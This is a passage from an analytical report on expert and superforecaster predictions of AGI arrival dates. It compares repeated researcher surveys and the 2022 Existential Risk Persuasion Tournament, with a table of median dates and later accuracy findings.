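Following the same people is the best way to rule out such effects. Zhang and colleagues matched 49 researchers' answers from 2016 and 2019, using the 2016 definition both times. Their combined date moved from 2062 to 2076, but the change was not statistically significant, and its direction depended on the format of the question. Among the 27 who received fixed probabilities, the median wait until an even chance fell from 47 years to 40, which moved the date about four years earlier. Among the 22 who received fixed periods, the median chance of arrival within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%.

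This comparison ended before GPT-3. According to Alexander, only 45 of the 2022 respondents had taken part in the earlier survey. A group of about that size had been too small to confirm even a 14-year shift. The surveys therefore show that the combined answers to the main question hardly changed, but they cannot show whether GPT-3 changed individual researchers' minds.

### The forecasting tournament of 2022

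Some people who spent months on the question gave similarly late dates, so haste alone does not explain the survey results. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a strong record in earlier tournaments, mostly on questions about politics and economics that resolved within a few years. Participants worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and could win prizes for persuasive ones.

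One question was when "advanced AI" would arrive. Its four conditions were much the same as those of Metaculus's strict question, except that the system had to learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge instead of assembling a model car. The table gives the forecasts as of 31 October, from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

| Group | People answering | Median date | 90% interval |
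|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 32 to 34 | 2060 | 2035 to 2120 |
| All experts | 23 to 24 | 2046 | 2029 to 2097 |
| AI experts | 9 | 2046 | 2029 to 2100 |

The superforecasters gave the same date as the researchers, 2060, but for a much easier target, since a system could meet all four conditions without doing any physical work. They were therefore considerably more sceptical than the researchers, and far more so than Metaculus users, whose medians that day were 2028 and 2040. They had also discussed the arguments for short timelines. Some teams cited scaling laws, recent progress in language models and Cotra's biological anchors report. Others argued that the scaling laws might not hold, in which case AGI would need new breakthroughs.

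Discussion during the tournament narrowed the spread of the superforecasters' median dates by 38%, while the AI experts' spread grew by 35%. There were only nine AI experts, so one or two people changing their minds could have moved the group's median by years.

Even these participants gave inconsistent answers. In a survey after the tournament, 38% of the superforecasters agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, but only 26% gave it at least an even chance by 2070. The superforecasters' median probability of AGI by 2070 was 13%, and the AI experts' was 20%. AGI here meant AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour entirely, or to change the world just as much. The survey offered no prizes for accuracy and included no discussion, so the answers may have been less careful.

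Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall on the 38 shorter-term questions resolved by mid-2025. However, the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants, especially superforecasters, had underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU. This is a reason to give the superforecasters' forecast of 2060 less weight, though being wrong about test scores a few years ahead does not prove that they were wrong about a date decades away.
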